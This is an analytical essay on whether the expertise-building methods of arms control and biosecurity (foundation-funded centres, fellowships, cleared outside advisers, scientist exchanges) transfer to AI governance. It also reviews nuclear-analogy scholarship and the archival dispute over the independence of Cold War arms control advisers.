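# Where Arms Control and Biosecurity Models of Building Expertise Fail to Transfer to AI Governance

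## How arms control and biosecurity trained their experts

Arms control limits weapons, above all nuclear weapons, through agreements that each side can check. Biosecurity aims to prevent harm from dangerous organisms, whether they escape from a laboratory or are released on purpose. Both fields need people who understand a difficult technology and can advise a government about it, and both built up a supply of them over several decades. AI governance, the much younger effort to set rules for artificial intelligence, needs the same kind of person.

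People who want to build the field of AI governance often look to the nuclear field. In February 2026 two American non-profits, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, held a roundtable on how lessons from the nuclear age apply to AI, summarised in the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites many works that look for lessons in the International Atomic Energy Agency, the verification of nuclear treaties, and the career of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who warned early of the atomic bomb. Most of these works deal with institutions and treaties. The narrower subject of how the nuclear field got its experts matters most to field-builders, the funders and organisers who try to create a lasting community of experts on a problem.

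### The parts of an expertise-building model

An expertise-building model is the way a field trains, pays, informs and places its policy experts. It has five parts: a source of knowledge, a funder, a way for outsiders to enter, a set of careers, and a task.

Knowledge about nuclear weapons came mostly from state laboratories, government-owned research sites such as Los Alamos in New Mexico. Some of it was tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing the work and that written accounts do not fully convey. A physicist who spends five years on treaty questions produces little physics in that time, so someone has to fund those years. In arms control, governments and private foundations paid. The analyst Michael Krepon writes in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that people like him could not have made a career of it without foundations such as MacArthur and Carnegie.

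Outsiders also need a way to learn what insiders know. Cold War governments made weapons knowledge legally secret by classifying it, and shared it with chosen outsiders who had security clearances and a need to know. Once trained, people need jobs. Krepon divides the arms control community outside government into policy-minded academics, activists and specialist non-profits, and each group offered somewhere to work. Experts also need a task, which is easy to overlook. Negotiators needed seismologists to help them decide whether anyone could check a ban on nuclear tests, and as long as they kept asking for that help, seismologists had a reason to stay in the field.

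### Five mechanisms in arms control

Arms control took shape as a field in the late 1950s, when, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, a group of American physicists and social scientists set out to stabilise the nuclear competition and reduce the risk of war. The field recruited and taught its experts through five main mechanisms. Whether those experts restrained the arms race is a separate question.

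Arms control trained some of its experts through state-funded verification research. Verification means checking whether a party keeps to an agreed limit, and for a test ban this meant telling small underground explosions from earthquakes. In September 1959 the US Defense Department began a programme called Vela to improve the science. Spending on seismology came to $202 million before 1970, and universities received about $6 million a year until 1983, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The programme also held workshops and funded research abroad, according to *Vela*, a history by DARPA, the agency that ran it. This training depended on steady funding. When Congress set up a new university programme in the 1990s, its budget was in trouble every year, and many leading seismologists chose not to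 take part, according to the National Research Council. The US government still funds university research partly to train experts. In December 2025 the NNSA (2025), the US nuclear security agency, renewed a grant of $25 million over five years to nine universities that work with six national laboratories, and described it partly as a way to find future employees. A sister consortium for verification links 14 universities and colleges with 13 laboratories and sites, according to PNNL's *National Nuclear Security Administration University Consortia*.

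University centres gave arms control experts a place to train and work outside government. In the early 1970s Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had advised President Eisenhower on disarmament, and McGeorge Bundy, president of the Ford Foundation, worried that the wartime generation of experts would leave no successors. In 1973 Ford set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control. Harvard received $3 million of this and used it to found what is now the Belfer Center. The centre supported eleven graduate and postdoctoral fellows in its first year and more than 400 research fellows over the next 25 years. Such centres could start quickly because scientists like Doty had already served in government and learned the subject there. They also needed funding for much longer than a single grant lasted. Cornell, which received $400,000 in 1973, later accepted an endowment from Ford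 after promising to add a yearly sum of its own, which it never paid.

Few young people were entering the nuclear field in the early 1980s, since many had turned away from security policy after the Vietnam War (Benedict, Platz and Schlater, *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*). The MacArthur Foundation paid for fellows at major universities, for scholars elsewhere, and for journalists, activists and independent analysts. Jerome Wiesner, the board member who pressed for the programme, hoped that newcomers would ask established scholars "rude questions". This works only if newcomers can learn enough from open writing and older colleagues to ask good questions, and if there is a post for them when the fellowship ends. The MacArthur Foundation's *Stanford University, Center for International Security and Cooperation* lists a $1 million endowment from 2021 that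 pays for a nuclear policy fellow every two years in perpetuity, so the funding will continue despite the foundation's exit from the field. *Negotiating Stability* (Cortino, 2025) describes a year in a newer programme, which a Washington think tank runs to train future arms control negotiators.

Experts from rival states also taught one another. The best-known setting is the Pugwash conferences, which British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* traces to a meeting of 22 scientists in Nova Scotia in July 1957, but a 1986 case shows more of how the learning happened. At a workshop in Moscow that May, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that scientists from both countries jointly run seismic stations around the Soviet and American test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, sought government approval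 over a weekend and signed. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July. Three years later, Soviet and American scientists tested radiation detectors on a nuclear-armed Soviet cruiser, and a Soviet instrument on a helicopter detected neutrons from a warhead 70 metres away. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) took part in this work and describe it favourably in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. They say it was possible because Gorbachev's backing secured the ship and a well-connected lawyer on the American side sped up the permits for the seismometers.

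Finally, some outsiders received clearances to learn government secrets while remaining employed by their universities. The standard example is Jason, a group that physicists formed in 1960, when the Pentagon paid them to spend a summer on its problems. Its members are leading academics whose clearances let them work on any problem, the public radio station WAMC reported. This arrangement required a government that owned the secrets, could lawfully share them, and continued to want the advice. In 2019 the Defense Department let its contract with Jason lapse. The nuclear security agency kept the group going with a short-term contract, according to the magazine Physics World, and that December Congress directed the Defense Department to reach a new arrangement with it, the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported.

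### Biosecurity

No state laboratory ever held most of the knowledge that matters for biosecurity. The people who can grow or alter a dangerous microbe, or treat the disease it causes, work in universities, hospitals, companies and government agencies, and most of them learned their skills for reasons unrelated to weapons. People building the field therefore had less trouble getting outsiders into closed sites than getting scattered specialists to think about misuse and get to know one another.

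Professional norms did part of that job. In 1974 molecular biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed on terms for resuming the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a profession scattered across many institutions but "largely self-regulating", whose members shared objectives and judged one another's grant proposals. People with those ties could keep to a voluntary halt. It did not satisfy everyone else, and about five years of hearings, town meetings and draft laws followed, in which biologists had to argue their case to laypeople.

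Biosecurity became a policy field later than arms control and owed a good deal to the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which spent $44.1 million on it between 2000 and 2010. The money supported, among other things, the research centre that is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The centre says it ran exercises and symposia and launched the field's first peer-reviewed journal. Sloan links its programme to a rise of more than 2,000 per cent in US government spending on biodefence over the same decade. The anthrax letters of 2001 probably explain much more of that rise than any grant did, but because the foundation started early, some trained people were already there when the government money came.

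Advisory boards let the government draw on specialists without taking them from their jobs. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which first met in 2005, has room for 25 voting members from fields including virology, veterinary medicine, law enforcement and scientific publishing. Because its members work elsewhere, the board costs only about $147,000 a year to run, excluding staff support. It is also easy to neglect. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lists five voting members and no meeting after November 2024. Meanwhile, the demand for expert judgement has grown. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that a White House policy of July 2026 replaced oversight based on a list of regulated pathogens with an approach that requires someone to weigh the possible consequences of the research.

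The part-time fellowship suits this scattered field well. Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity, which began in 2012, lasts ten months and does not require fellows to relocate. They attend a few multi-day meetings, and the organisers pay for travel, meals and lodging, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship*. The 2026 class includes staff of the European Commission, the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the UK Home Office and a defence contractor. More than 270 people applied for its 25 places, and the programme, which the funder Open Philanthropy supports, has over 330 alumni, the centre reported in *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025). Most fellows arrive with technical or professional knowledge from their jobs, so the programme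 adds policy background and contacts rather than teaching subjects like microbiology, which a few meetings a year could not cover.

### Four disanalogies and a test

A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that weakens an inference from one to the other. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes one such difference, which is that private companies as well as governments are competing to develop frontier AI. Four disanalogies matter for training experts.

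- The knowledge of how to build the most capable AI models sits mainly in frontier AI companies, the private firms that train those models.
- AI changes fast, so what an expert learns may go out of date within a career or even within a training programme.
- States rarely classify AI knowledge, and much of what outsiders cannot see is under trade secrecy, which a company keeps and can lift by its own consent.
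- AI has no clear physical chokepoint, meaning a scarce material or machine without which nobody could build the technology and which inspectors could count or suppliers withhold.

None of these rules out every borrowed mechanism, because different mechanisms depended on different conditions. A part-time fellowship did not need a physical chokepoint, and Jason did not need knowledge to be in private hands. Each mechanism should therefore be tested separately, by identifying the condition it depended on and checking whether AI meets it. If AI does not, the next step is to look for a substitute that could serve the same purpose.

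Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation has relied on retired weapons scientists such as Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and later became the center's co-director. In November 2010 North Korean scientists showed him and two colleagues a new uranium-enrichment plant with 2,000 centrifuges (Hecker, 2010, *What I Found in North Korea*). He could understand what he saw and then publish it. According to a later report that Hecker co-wrote, his visits, at least one a year from 2004 to 2010, added substantially to what outsiders knew of the North Korean programme. People inside and outside the US government sought his advice long after he had stopped running the laboratory (Guinnessy, 2011, *Visiting North Korea*).

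This way of building expertise relied on former insiders working at universities. It depended on several conditions, including that insiders could leave and still speak usefully within the secrecy rules. The plainest condition was that their knowledge kept its value. Hecker visited the plant thirteen years after he gave up the directorship, and the physics of enriching uranium had not changed. Technical knowledge of AI does not keep its value in the same way. A researcher who left frontier research in 2013 left four years before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Such a person might still understand how a research group makes decisions, or how managers behave when a rival is ahead, and that would be useful to a policy centre.

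Instead of retired scientists, a centre could rotate in researchers on a year's leave from a company, so that someone on its staff always has recent experience. But unlike Hecker, who had finished running his laboratory when he came to Stanford, these researchers would expect to return to their employer and so would have a reason not to annoy it.

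## Comparative studies: what scholars and practitioners say differs

Scholars have compared AI with nuclear weapons for about a decade, mostly to ask whether states could copy a nuclear treaty or agency for AI. They have also identified most of the differences that matter for training experts, and their comparisons are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether the nuclear field's ways of developing experts would suit AI.

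### Forty-three works that draw on nuclear history

Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed this literature in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and policy reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace". She then scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. Her review included 43 works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear case. She excluded works that barely engaged with nuclear history or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued that existing law should cover particular military uses of AI.

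A critic who thinks nuclear history has nothing to teach AI policy would probably not base recommendations on it, and so would not be among the 43. The review therefore cannot show how widely scholars accept the analogy. It is better evidence on the differences, because these authors named them despite having some reason to play them down.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Some works cover the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first plans for international control. Others cover security and strategy, including a proposal that rival states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. A large group covers international institutions and agreements. Many of these discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, and most of those stress its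 limits as a model. The newest works cover domestic safety regulation and draw on nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance.

None of these areas is about how a field produces its experts, though several authors touch on it. Katja Grace's study of Szilárd found that he had at best limited success in getting physicists to keep fission research secret, but that the attempt probably made them more aware of where their work could lead. Writers on regulation want deep technical expertise inside the regulator. Some scholars, including Matthijs Maas, look to expert communities where formal verification is impractical. Jeffrey Ding comes closest to the subject in his study of American efforts, some of them failures, to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because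 each side risked exposing sensitive information. One would expect this if much of the knowledge was tacit.

The search may explain some of the neglect. None of Hatz's example terms concerns training, fellowships or expertise, and a history of arms control fellowships that mentioned AI only in passing would not have qualified.

In these works, scholars and practitioners most often name five differences: AI is software while nuclear weapons need physical material, AI progresses much faster, private industry dominates it, it is harder to monitor, and the world has not agreed on its dangers as it did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Legal secrecy is not among these differences, though several of the works discuss whether secrecy helps or harms. Those works treat secrecy as a policy that AI developers might adopt, but for someone designing a training programme, the more practical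 question is whose permission an outsider needs.

Disagreement about the dangers of AI could seriously hinder field-builders. In political science, an epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who advise governments and share causal beliefs and policy aims. A programme that trains people who fear human extinction alongside people who think that fear is a distraction may produce capable individuals who never form such a network. Full agreement cannot be a requirement, since arms control experts argued for decades about deterrence and other questions, but they already agreed that a nuclear explosion would be a disaster.

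Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ a great deal. It gives analysts a vocabulary for strategic competition and warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once made similar ones about the atom. Hatz distinguishes these uses from the direct transfer of a policy, which does require close similarity. Her defence applies to a foundation that looks to the nuclear field for warnings, but a foundation that copies a nuclear fellowship for AI is making a direct transfer and has to check that the conditions match.

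### The Washington roundtable

Practitioners raised many of the same differences at the February 2026 roundtable, which drew more than 60 people from government, universities, think tanks, industry and philanthropy. According to the Federation of American Scientists, participants stressed that governments developed and paid for nuclear weapons and still control them, while private companies lead and fund most AI research. Several objected to how often Washington invokes the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. They argued that the US government is not the main builder of AI and cannot manage it through centralised secrecy or direct control. A government in that position also cannot give outsiders clearance to learn the secrets, as it did with Jason.

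Several speakers described a "translation problem". Policymakers often know too little about current models to write precise rules. Developers often do not know how nuclear forces operate or how leaders make decisions in a crisis, so they cannot foresee how their systems would behave in those settings. The two groups do not yet share a language, assumptions or incentives.

In arms control, a single person, such as Doty or Hecker, often did the translating. The roundtable's remedies instead connect people who stay in their own jobs. They include technical briefings, joint exercises in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, recurring unofficial dialogues, and regular exchanges between policy staff and the people who build models. These are easier to arrange than a change of career, but an adviser who depends on briefings learns mainly what the developer chooses to explain and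 is therefore in a weaker position than Doty or Hecker was.

The translation problem came up in a discussion of AI inside nuclear weapons systems, where the gap between the two groups is probably widest. Governments are also likely to classify much of this work, so AI policy experts in this area would need security clearances after all. Both problems would be smaller for an adviser on AI in hiring or education.

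The meeting is weak evidence of how common these views are. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, paid for it, and people who accept an invitation to discuss nuclear lessons for AI probably already believe such lessons exist. The Federation of American Scientists attributes remarks to "participants" or "several speakers" and gives no counts, so a reader cannot tell whether the people from industry saw the translation problem the same way as the officials.

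### Opposing uses of the analogy

Writers who agree on the differences still give conflicting advice. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison write that history "is not a cookbook". They name three differences: private companies lead the development of AI, AI is digital while weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count, and AI advances too fast for lengthy negotiations. They recommend creating an agency comparable to the IAEA after national efforts and formal negotiations. They also recommend an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists, modeled on Track II diplomacy, in which private individuals from rival states hold talks without their governments' formal endorsement.

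The agency is hard to reconcile with Kissinger and Allison's own list, since the IAEA works by accounting for physical material. The scientists' group fits the list better, because people can meet and teach one another without anything to count. But Kissinger and Allison base their confidence in the group on talks with "key scientists in both governments", even though they say that company scientists are far ahead of any government effort. The most useful members would be company employees, who would need their employers' consent as well as their governments'. Velikhov, the Soviet physicist who arranged the seismic stations of 1986, had to persuade only his government.

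Fujimoto and Benz (2026) are researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a position paper for a leading machine learning conference, they argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past but that its diplomats and technical tools are not ready for military AI. They illustrate this with the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, so experts developed a detector that told them apart by their neutrons. Any trained person could check the reading against an objective standard. Nobody has a comparable way to establish that an AI model will not escalate a conflict. Arms control veterans therefore cannot simply reuse the old instruments, and AI researchers are best placed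 to invent new ones.

Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons for choosing the nuclear case: the stakes are comparable, hostile powers have a longer record of verifiable agreements on nuclear weapons than on anything else, and AI researchers already have intuitions about nuclear deterrence. The last reason is about the audience and would hold even if the technologies had little in common. It is a fair reason to choose a teaching example, but it doesn't support the idea that the same institutions would work for AI.

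They advise AI researchers to learn how arms control experts understand agreements, strategic stability, verification and deterrence. They expect some of these researchers to question the claim that deterrence requires the ability to retaliate catastrophically. They also call for places where the two groups can talk, and cite Pugwash. They do not settle who would pay an AI researcher for years spent on diplomacy.

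Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, nuclear policy analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, criticize the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. They argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful general tool that its users can improve. In a podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) add that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. If they are right, the field needs fewer treaty negotiators and more people who can draft domestic rules, test models and question companies, and arms control fellowships were not designed to train many such people.

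Panda thinks AI specialists should study nuclear verification. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) complains that AI writers do not distinguish carefully enough between two kinds of checking. The IAEA works inside a state to check that its civilian nuclear programme remains civilian. Arms control verification lets states check one another's compliance with an agreement, sometimes through intrusive inspection and sometimes entirely from a distance. The distinction matters for a curriculum because the first involves accounting for material in a known facility, while the second involves comparing a rival's conduct with its promises. Panda and McKeon also say that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, so an AI engineer who learned only the technical part would be unprepared for the political obstacles.

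In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) reaches a similar position on different grounds, calling the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality and mutual vulnerability, and an AI race that might give one side a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. But arms control scholars have developed ways to judge what an inspector can observe, what an inspection gives away and how much doubt a government should accept. A teacher could use that material in a course on AI even if the United States and China never sign an agreement.

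In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) is most concerned about the Manhattan Project as a model for AI. She notes that a US commission on China recommended a similar programme for advanced AI and that the energy secretary called the present race "Manhattan Project 2". She also examines a comparison between the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model. She finds the comparison helpful as a warning about concentrating power in one person. It misleads about how harm occurs, because a nuclear launch kills directly, while a released model causes harm later, when people misuse it. Someone trained on launch decisions would study the moment of decision closely and might pay too little attention to what users do in the following months.

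All these writers agree about what differs, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because they read one another, and Fujimoto and Benz take their list of differences directly from Kissinger and Allison. They still disagree about how much of nuclear practice works without state ownership and countable material, and the answer depends on the practice.

### Copying an institution and copying a way of training

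The best-known public proposals are for agencies. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, also cited the IAEA as a model, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Critics reply that such an agency would not work for AI. They may well be right, but their argument does not show field-builders that fellowships modeled on nuclear ones would also fail.

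The same difference between fields can severely weaken an agency but barely affect a training programme. An inspectorate that cannot count the dangerous material cannot do what the IAEA does, which is why some proposals in Hatz's review involve counting chips instead. A fellow learning to brief a minister does not need to count anything. Private ownership, however, can be a bigger problem for a training programme than for an agency. A state can pass a law that binds its companies to a treaty, but that law does not give a university professor experience of training a frontier model.

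Biosecurity has trained policy experts even though the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification regime. Fujimoto and Benz explain why decades of negotiation never produced one: private industry was involved as well as governments, research capabilities had spread around the world, and most of the research served both peaceful and hostile purposes. All of this is also true of AI, so the convention is a poor precedent for AI inspections. Biosecurity trained its experts under the same conditions, through part-time programmes such as the Emerging Leaders fellowship. Scattered and partly private knowledge made inspection difficult, but it did not hinder a programme that recruits people who already have that knowledge.

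The Biological Weapons Convention has no routine inspections, so biosecurity experts get little practice in carrying them out, and a seminar cannot replace that practice. A part-time AI fellowship could likewise teach people how a government makes decisions and introduce them to one another without making any of them competent inspectors.

Participants in the roundtable made a similar distinction. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they doubted that anyone could build an AI counterpart to the whole nuclear nonproliferation regime, but several thought recurring expert dialogues and exchanges among allies were plausible starting points.

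Nuclear history cannot prove that a plausible method of building expertise works. Hatz reports Toby Ord's warning that history offers no counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe's that there is only one nuclear case and its records may be biased. Nobody can know how many arms control experts would have emerged without the Ford Foundation's grants, because Hiroshima, large defence budgets and fear of war were also drawing physicists to the subject. Biosecurity provides a second case, but the effect of Sloan's grants is similarly hard to separate from that of the anthrax letters. These cases can show that a mechanism operated under certain conditions, but not how much it contributed or whether it would have worked without the other factors.

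The 1963 test-ban talks offer some clues about what keeps training going when diplomacy fails. Early that year, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable, and that neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. The US government kept funding university seismologists anyway, because it wanted to know about Soviet underground explosions whether or not a treaty banned them.

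Panda and McKeon urge AI specialists to prepare technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. This work will need a funder with a reason to keep paying when nobody is negotiating. A defence ministry that wants to track foreign AI projects has such a reason, but it would probably classify the results. A foundation could let the results be published, but it would have to be willing to wait for negotiations to begin.

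## Archival history: how independent were the arms control experts?

Field-builders copy arms control partly because they believe its experts restrained the arms race. In the early 1990s, political scientists supported this belief with a theory of how a small group of specialists could change the policy of two superpowers. In 2025, the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson challenged this account with archival evidence. He argues that leading arms control experts also worked for the weapons industry, and so were much less independent than they appeared.

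### How an idea became a treaty

Peter Haas introduced the theory of epistemic communities in a 1992 special issue of the political science journal *International Organization* (Volume 46, Number 1). He held that members of an epistemic community must share causal beliefs, policy aims, values, and standards for deciding whether a claim is true. Economists as a whole do not qualify, because they share standards of proof but want different policies. A lobby whose members agree only on policy aims does not qualify either. Haas expected epistemic communities to have the most influence when officials face an unfamiliar technical problem and cannot predict the results of their choices.

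In *The emergence of cooperation*, in the same issue, Adler (1992) used the theory to explain the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their territory undefended against each other's missiles. Adler argued that military power alone cannot explain why two enemies made such an odd agreement, and that they first needed a theory that made it sensible.

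In the late 1950s, American strategists developed the idea of strategic stability. Some worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force funded, and others at Harvard and MIT. They reasoned that if each side's missiles can survive a surprise attack, neither side gains by attacking first. It follows that defending cities can be dangerous. A country that expects to block most of the enemy's retaliation has less reason to hold back from striking first, and its rival will build more missiles to get through the defenses.

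The US government then took up these ideas. When John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, he made Jerome Wiesner his science adviser. Wiesner was an MIT engineer who much later pressed for the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear programme. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara hired analysts from RAND. People who had helped write the theory were now drafting budgets and negotiating positions.

Finally, American scientists explained the ideas to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash meetings and in a smaller joint study group that Paul Doty helped to run. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Kosygin was unconvinced because he thought defending one's own people was plainly moral. Five years later his government signed a treaty that limited each country to two defended sites with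 100 interceptors each.

Adler describes the arms control community as several factions that shared enough common ground to work against the same rivals. According to Wilson's early research, summarised in CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, strategic analysts wanted a fixed balance of deterrence, while Wiesner wanted a comprehensive system of controls that would keep correcting the arms race. The factions' common ground despite such differences is mildly encouraging for AI governance, whose experts disagree about which dangers matter.

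Experts also needed states that would act on their ideas. In the issue's concluding essay, *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, Adler and Haas (1992) wrote that international cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support the practices that epistemic communities create. Many of the US–Russian nuclear programmes of the 1990s, for example, faltered despite support from networks of scientists. According to *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

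Some field-builders use Adler's history as a model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *The emergence of cooperation*, recommends the article as evidence that communities of experts can influence powerful institutions. It compares the arms controllers to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Matthijs Maas applied the same history to military AI in a 2019 article. He argued that arms races are not inevitable, because states have slowed or redirected the spread of nuclear weapons, and that small, well-organised communities of experts can set arms control in motion. Maas was writing about weapons that governments buy and command, so the nuclear precedent fits his case better than it would fit a general-purpose model that a company sells to the public.

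Even some admirers of the scientists credit other people with the treaty. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who worked with several of them, wrote in Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* that public opposition to nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs forced President Nixon to negotiate. If he is right, the experts mattered partly because they gave worried residents and senators technical arguments. That work takes different training from persuading officials in private.

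### Wilson's case against the advisers

In *Strange Stability*, Wilson (2025) uses private letters, government records and evidence of payments to argue that the leading advisers served the institutions they claimed to restrain. He summarised his case in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*.

Part of the disagreement is about the order of events. American strategists were talking about protecting their retaliatory weapons before they talked about strategic stability, so the theory cannot have led them to that policy. Wilson says they later applied the theory flexibly, often to justify what they already preferred. Adler's argument depends on the idea coming before the policy, so it would be undermined if Wilson's sequence held everywhere. That sequence probably does not hold for the ABM Treaty. Armies have always wanted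 to protect their own weapons, but giving up the defence of cities was new, and strategists had argued for it for years before the American and Soviet governments agreed.

Wilson calls the advisers "R&D elites" because they represented powerful institutions, including successful weapons contractors, and always argued for more research and development. They also put great effort into rejecting disarmament, arguing that nobody could verify it and that the first country to rearm would gain a big advantage. Wilson points out that these conclusions were convenient for organisations that developed weapons. The conclusions may still have been correct, since it is hard to prove that a country has no hidden warheads, whatever the advisers' interests were.

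Wilson calls the resulting bargain the "doctrine of development without deployment", according to J. Nathan Matias, a social scientist who studies the technology industry, in an essay also titled *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026). An adviser who held this doctrine could oppose building a missile defence, which pleased critics of the arms race, while supporting research on it, which kept laboratories and contractors in business. The position also has an ordinary justification, since a government can learn from research whether a missile defence could work and can insure itself in case the other side finds one that does. The 1972 treaty limited deployment but left laboratory research legal, so it can be read either as a success for the experts' theory, in line with Adler, or as their bargain written into law, in line with Wilson.

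Wilson described the arms control experts more mildly in the earlier summary of his doctoral project, which the grants database Grantome reproduces. He wrote that they "mixed multiple roles and commitments" and did not have to choose between serving the state and opposing it. The publisher's description of his book calls many of them "creatures of the Pentagon and corporate defense contractors". Both descriptions could fit a physicist who took a consulting fee and gave blunt advice, but the later one adds the claim that the fee influenced the advice, which a payment record alone cannot establish.

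### The dispute over Bethe and Garwin

The fiercest argument about Wilson's work concerns two physicists, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin. Bethe, a Nobel laureate, led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. Garwin worked on the hydrogen bomb as a young man and then spent most of his career at IBM. In March 1968 they published an article in Scientific American on how an attacker could get past missile defences, including Sentinel, which the US government had just decided to build. The article helped make them models of the independent scientist. *In Memoriam*, by Garwin and von Hippel, later described Bethe as "a citizen-advocate seeking to stem the arms race".

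In Wilson's version, as Matias retells it, Bethe and Garwin submitted a draft that supported the weapon, and the magazine's editors steered them into opposing it. Both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published Wilson's article about the episode in January 2026, followed by four critical replies. Two of the critics were close to the men Wilson accused. Von Hippel had worked with both physicists, and Tom Garwin is Richard Garwin's son. The other two were Herbert Lin and the historian Barton Bernstein.

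Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, went through Wilson's documents one at a time. In a 1960 passage about Nike-Zeus, an early missile defence, the president's science advisers wrote that there "may be valid arguments", and Wilson dropped the "may" in his article. Wilson says Bethe recommended $335 million for missile defence that year, but Bernstein finds the letter ambiguous and thinks Bethe may have been endorsing a cut of $63 million. Wilson quotes accurately from an advisory panel's 18-page report from October 1965, but leaves out a warning early in the report that deployment might be to the long-term "net disadvantage" of the United States.

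Bernstein objects most to what Wilson infers about motive. Wilson concedes that it is hard to say why the two physicists accepted the magazine's changes, but he suggests they calculated that they could publicly oppose the Pentagon and remain insiders. Bernstein sees no evidence that they made this calculation.

These criticisms weaken Wilson's account of why the physicists acted more than his account of what they did. Bernstein suggests that the 1965 panel was divided and offered supporters of missile defence continued research to avoid giving them deployment. On that reading, the panel still favoured development without deployment, but because of committee politics rather than money. He also points out that the 1968 article discussed reducing a defence's effectiveness, although the magazine advertised it as showing how to "nullify" any system yet proposed, and that the text left some room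 for a light defence. If so, the two men had not publicly ruled out what they supported in private, which weakens the charge of duplicity. But it also makes them more moderate critics than their reputation suggests, which is part of what Wilson set out to show.

The evidence of financial ties to defence contractors differs between Garwin and Bethe. Bernstein asks for proof that Garwin consulted for any outside defence contractor after 1952, and strongly doubts that he did. He does not deny that Bethe did such work, but objects to Wilson's assumption that Bethe's "financial involvement with defense contracting" often shaped his views. Even if Garwin had no outside contracts, his employer, IBM, had a large defence business of its own.

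Other historians cannot easily settle the matter because six of the documents in Wilson's article come from Bethe's papers, which the government has since closed on national security grounds. Bernstein has asked Wilson to put his copies online. Publishers Weekly's favourable review of *Strange Stability* accepts that the advisers had a financial incentive to escalate the arms race and also developed weapons for private companies, but a short trade review is not an independent check of the archives.

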